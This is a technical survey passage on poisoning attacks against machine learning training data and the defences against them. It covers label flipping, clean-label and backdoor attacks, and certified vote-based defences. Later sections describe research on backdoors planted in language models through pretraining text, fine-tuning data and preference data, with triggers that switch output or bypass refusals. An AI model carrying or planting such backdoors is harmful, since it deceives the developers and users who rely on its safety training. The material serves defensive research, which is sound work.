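A single budget also forces the developer to decide how large a change in pixels counts the same as a changed label, and there is rarely a natural answer. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe an alternative by Bertsimas and colleagues for support vector machines, with two separate limits. Each input may move by at most ρ, and at most Γ labels in the training set may be wrong. Setting Γ to 0 allows only input changes, and setting ρ to 0 allows only label flips. Someone who has audited a sample of labels can choose Γ from the number of mistakes.

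The choice of loss function can matter more for resisting wrong training labels than the kind of attack a framework assumes. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, assume that the attacker cannot change labels, yet in their experiments their linear classifier withstood mislabelled training points better than one trained with the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines. They minimise the worst-case probability of an error, which leads to a "ramp" loss that never exceeds 1. A mislabelled point with a margin of −5 adds 1 to the ramp loss, 6 to the hinge loss and about 5 to the logistic loss, so with the hinge or logistic loss a few mislabelled points far from the boundary can pull it towards them.

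## Defending against flipped labels and clean-label poisoning

The right defence against poisoned training data depends on which part of the data the attacker can change. If the attacker can only flip labels, every training input is genuine, and the developer can use the inputs to find suspicious labels or to limit the effect of each flip. If the attacker supplies inputs with correct labels, checking the labels won't reveal the attack, so the developer needs a method that works whether the attacker controls the inputs, the labels or both. On photographs, such methods lose more accuracy and withstand far fewer changes than defences against flipped labels alone.

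### Flips that an attacker chooses

Spam filters learn from labels that users supply, so a spammer can report legitimate emails as spam and mark spam as harmless. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls part of the training data can subvert the training of a support vector machine. Their attacker looks for the set of label flips that causes the most errors on separate validation data. They proposed correcting the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples from which the machine computes its boundary.

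Comparing every possible set of label flips to find the most damaging one is not feasible. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets. The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) instead chooses flips one at a time. At each step, it tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that does the most damage. For 20 flips out of 100, this takes 1,810 training runs, which is quick for a linear classifier.

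They tested the attack on three two-class tasks with 100 training examples each. Flipping 20 labels raised the average error to 2.8 times its original level on breast cancer records, 6.0 times on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 times on spam. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, so these figures describe a near-worst case.

### Relabelling from the neighbours

The most damaging label flips tend to fall far from the boundary between the classes, where a flipped example is surrounded by examples with the opposite label. Paudice and colleagues therefore find the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a set threshold, they give the example that label. With ten neighbours and a threshold of 80%, a flipped spam email with nine neighbours labelled "spam" gets its correct label back, while one with six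 keeps the wrong label.

Relabelling with a threshold of 50% undid most of the damage. With 20% of labels flipped, the error was close to its original level on the breast cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly, probably because it overwrote some correct labels. Higher thresholds avoided some of this increase but gave less protection. The developer also needs a small validation set that the attacker cannot reach, which Paudice and colleagues used to choose k.

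The method has little evidence to use near the class boundary, where a correctly labelled example has neighbours from both classes. A low threshold may overwrite that example's label, while a high one leaves flipped labels in place. Paudice and colleagues argue that the mistakes should fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm, but they did not measure errors near the boundary separately.

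An attacker who expects this defence can also use it to corrupt correct labels. If the attacker flips most of the labels in a small region, the remaining correctly labelled points have mostly mislabelled neighbours, so the defence relabels them wrongly too. Paudice and colleagues leave attackers who try to avoid detection to future work.

### A vote over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, do not try to find the flipped labels. They build a classifier that comes with a certificate for each test input, stating how many training labels an attacker could flip without changing the answer. For two classes, the idea is as follows:

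1. Flip each training label at random with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the result and record its answer on the test input.
3. Average over all the random flips and return the more common answer.

If an attacker changes r labels before the random flipping begins, the distribution of noisy training sets changes only a little. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and find that it equals r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). Let p be the share of the vote that the winning answer receives. A general theorem shows that the winner stays the same while the divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certificate:

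r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

With p = 99%, the certificate covers no flips at q = 10% but 19 at q = 40%. More noise hides the attacker's changes better, but it also lowers p by making the classifiers worse and their votes more divided. The best q depends on the data.

With little noise, a useful certificate requires a nearly unanimous vote. Certifying 100 flips at q = 10% requires the losing answer's share to be below 10⁻¹⁵³, which is too small to establish by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A standard inequality then bounds the probability that random flips push this sum across the decision threshold. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, and on most of their datasets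 computing it takes about as long as an ordinary prediction.

A linear classifier needs good features, and the developer cannot learn those from labels that may be poisoned. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a feature-extracting network on the other eight digits to build a classifier that tells 1s from 7s. The defended classifier was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

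They also tested it on classifying photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images. An attacker could make the undefended model misclassify more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per test image. The defended model was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, it was certifiably correct on half of the test images at 175 flips. These certificates hold even if the attacker chooses a different set of flips for every test image, so they apply to the targeted attacker from the theory of poisoning.

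### Splitting the data and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by making sure that each training example can influence only one vote. Their method also works with deep networks:

1. Divide the training set into k groups with a rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
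2. Train one model on each group. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model.
3. Let the models vote on a test input and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes one group, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer withstands up to (a − b)/2 changes when the leader wins ties and (a − b − 1)/2 when it loses them, both rounded down.

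Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. Changing nine votes produces a 25–25 tie, so the certificate covers nine changes if ties go to the original leader. Otherwise it covers eight, which would leave the vote at 26 to 24.

The number of label flips this covers depends on how the developer forms the groups. If an example's group depends only on its input, flipping its label leaves it in the same group and affects only one model, so the 34–16 vote withstands nine flips, or eight if a tie goes against the leader. Levine and Feizi ensure this in their version for label flipping by sorting the images by pixel values and assigning them to the groups in turn.

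Levine and Feizi's general certificate counts a flipped label as two changes, deleting the old example and inserting a relabelled one, so a certificate of eight or nine changes covers only four flips. Counting each flip twice is necessary if the grouping rule uses the label, because a flip could then move the example to another group and affect two models. It is overcautious for their pixel-sum rule, which ignores the label, as they point out in an appendix.

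When the attacker can only flip labels, the models can also share features learned from all the training inputs, and each model needs only the labels in its own group. The table shows the effect on the certified size, which is the attack size at which half of the test images are still both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | What the attacker changes | Models | Certified size | Accuracy without an attack |
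|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Labels only | 3,000 | 645 flips | 93.9% |
| MNIST | Inserts or deletes examples | 3,000 | 509 changes | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 392 flips | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inserts or deletes examples | 50 | 9 changes | 70.2% |
| German traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 176 flips | 95.8% |
| German traffic signs | Inserts or deletes examples | 50 | 20 changes | 89.2% |

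On CIFAR-10, a developer who can trust the inputs gets a certificate more than 40 times as large, and accuracy 19 percentage points higher, than one who cannot. A single model trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled photographs is right 56% of the time, while one that has features from all 50,000 photographs is right 76% of the time with only 50 labels.

Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less training data. For insertions and deletions on CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models reduced the certificate from nine changes to five and accuracy from 70% to 56%.

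In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each model a single label. They first sorted all images of 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels, then had each labelled image vote on which cluster contained which digit. The method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction would stay correct even if any 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8%) were flipped. This is consistent with the theoretical result that flipping 10% of labels can force an error of 20%, because that result concerns the least favourable data. Here the images can be almost fully separated by digit without labels, which are needed only to identify the digit in each cluster.

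These certificates also apply when the developer's data are already poisoned. If an attacker flipped no more labels than the certificate covers, training on the clean labels would have produced the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, because 34 of 50 models can vote for the wrong class without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore count a test image as certified only if the answer is also correct.

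### Correctly labelled images that mislead a model

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who cannot control the labels can still determine how a network classifies one chosen test image, without lowering the network's overall accuracy.

*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a clean-label attack in which the attacker slightly changes a training image so that people see the same object, but the network's internal features resemble those of a chosen test image. For example, an attacker who wants a network to classify a particular fish as a dog could alter a dog photograph so that its features resemble those of the fish. The photograph's label, "dog", is still correct. Training on it teaches the network to associate those features with dogs,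 which may move the boundary between the classes far enough that the network classifies the fish as a dog.

One such image was enough when the developer used transfer learning, which reuses a network already trained for another task. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 altered images, each containing a faint overlay of the target, when the whole network trained on the new data, because its features can then change and separate an altered image from the target. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made altered images that also affected networks the attacker could not inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success against networks trained from random starting weights.

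Backdoor attacks can also use correctly labelled images. Early attacks added a trigger pattern to images with obviously wrong labels, which a person inspecting the data might notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) instead added the trigger to plausible, correctly labelled images whose normal features were hard for a network to use. The network came to rely on the trigger because it was easier to learn.

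An auditor who relabels clean-label poisoned images will agree with the recorded labels. Relabelling from nearest neighbours also fails if the altered image stays close to its original, because its neighbours have the same correct label. Zhu and colleagues point out that overall accuracy doesn't reveal a targeted attack either, because the attack causes wrong answers only on specific inputs. Qiu notes that, for the same reason, a defence that discards training examples when they lower measured accuracy is likely to miss the poisoned images.

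People who relabel the images can catch the attack only if the overlay is so strong that they no longer recognise the original object. A researcher who claims that an attack is clean-label should therefore show the altered images to people, as a tester would for attacks on test inputs.

### What remains when the labels are correct

Levine and Feizi's general certificate covers clean-label poisoning because it allows any insertion or deletion of training examples. With 50 models, the certificate for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph covers only nine added images, and accuracy without an attack is only 70%. Altering an image counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate covers at most four altered images. On MNIST, the same kind of certificate covers about 500 additions at 93% accuracy.

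Levine and Feizi also describe a certified defense by Weber and colleagues that adds random noise to the training inputs. Its guarantee assumes that labels stay unchanged and limits the ℓ2 size of the attacker's total change across every pixel in the training set. For the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, the largest certificate Weber and colleagues reported was an ℓ2 distance of 2 pixels for the whole set. The defense takes a vote among classifiers, each of which must train on a noisy copy of the full dataset.

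Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their certificate for label flips also protects against clean-label attacks, because changing an image so that its features no longer fit its label resembles changing the label. But their proof does not cover such attacks, since it assumes that every training input stays fixed. Changing an input alters the weights that the classifier gives to the labels, and the formula for r does not account for that.

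Without a certificate, developers can still make the attack harder. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, the attack took about 50 altered images instead of one when the whole network was trained rather than reusing fixed features, although this required more computation and training data. Developers can also limit how many examples each contributor supplies, which makes even a small certificate useful. A guarantee against nine added examples covers a contributor who can add only eight, as long as contributors do not work together.

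### Pretraining text has no labels to flip

Large language models first learn from web text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so a poisoned web page has no annotator's label for an attacker to flip or a developer to check.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many such pages an attacker needs. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half, including every model with 7 billion parameters or more, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the best amount for a given model size. The other half, all with fewer than 7 billion parameters,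 were trained on half or twice that amount. The largest models were therefore trained on far more clean text than the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The poisoning was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less predictable. An increase above 50 indicated clearly damaged text.

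The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, whose extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it teaches the model little that would contradict the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

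They found the same pattern when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, but how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

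Fine-tuning data are easier to inspect because each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give, which works like a label. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But each poisoned example contained a harmful answer, so a reviewer who read it could see that the answer was wrong.

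Partition-and-vote certificates do not scale to this problem. Withstanding 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so at least 500 models would have to vote the same way. If 500 models split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the largest model.

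Developers' remaining defences are filtering documents before training, searching the finished model for backdoors, and training further on clean text. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

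Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or produce insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, and they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough is therefore well supported for the attacks they tried, but it may not hold for more harmful ones.

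### Flipped preferences

After pretraining a language model, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The choice is a label, so an attacker among the raters can flip it. Some developers use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Others train the language model on the choices directly.

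Both approaches are vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr that planted a backdoor through the reward model's training data, and a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues that showed attacks on direct training are also feasible. Neither study varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so they leave open whether a fixed number of poisoned preference pairs is enough even as the dataset grows, as it was for web text.

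A change to the training objective can correct for random flips. Let d be the score of the answer that the rater preferred minus the score of the other one, and let loss(d) be the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−d)). If raters' choices flip at random with a known probability η below one half, the developer can replace the usual loss with

[(1 − η) loss(d) − η loss(−d)] / (1 − 2η).

A flip changes the sign of d. When the corrected loss is averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong preference cancel, leaving the ordinary loss for the true preference. For example, suppose η is 10% and the model scores the truly better answer 2 points higher. The ordinary loss for the true choice is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.123 when the record is right and 2.377 when it is flipped, so its average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127.

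This correction does not stop an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip. Suppose the attacker flips all 500 pairs that contain a trigger phrase in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. The overall flip rate is 0.5%, so correcting for it barely changes the loss. But every recorded choice among the pairs with the trigger is wrong, so the model still learns the attacker's preference when the trigger appears.

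Developers can ask other raters to judge the same pairs, but honest disagreement makes a few flips hard to detect. Suppose two honest raters disagree on 25% of pairs. If one starts flipping 5% of choices at random, disagreement rises only to 27.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 1,200 pairs that both people have rated. Checking all the pairs that share an unusual phrase would be a more efficient way to find a backdoor.

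A vote among reward models could provide a certificate for flipped preferences, because choosing between two answers is a two-class problem. If 50 reward models vote 34 to 16 and each flip affects only one model, the result withstands eight or nine flips, depending on how ties are broken. Preference datasets often list the preferred answer first, so a flip changes the order of the record. If pairs are grouped using the whole record, this could move the pair to another group and affect two models. Sorting the two answers alphabetically before assigning the pair to a group avoids this. The certificate would cover each comparison separately, but not the behaviour of a language model later trained on many such comparisons.

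### Matching the defence to the attacker

| Attacker | What the developer can inspect | Defence | What a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips labels of chosen examples | Genuine inputs, and labels that people can check again | Relabelling from neighbours | Nothing |
| Flips labels of chosen examples | Genuine inputs, which can supply features and decide the groups | A vote over random labels, or over separate groups of labels | A number of flips for each test input, often in the hundreds |
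| Adds or alters correctly labelled images | Sources of the images and the trained model; label checks find nothing | A vote over separate groups of examples | A number of insertions and deletions, small for photographs |
| Plants documents in pretraining text | Text, its sources and the trained model | Filtering, searches for backdoors, further clean training | Nothing practical for large models |
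| Flips preferences between answers | Prompts, answers and second opinions on the choices | Repeated rating, or a vote among reward models | A number of flips for each comparison |
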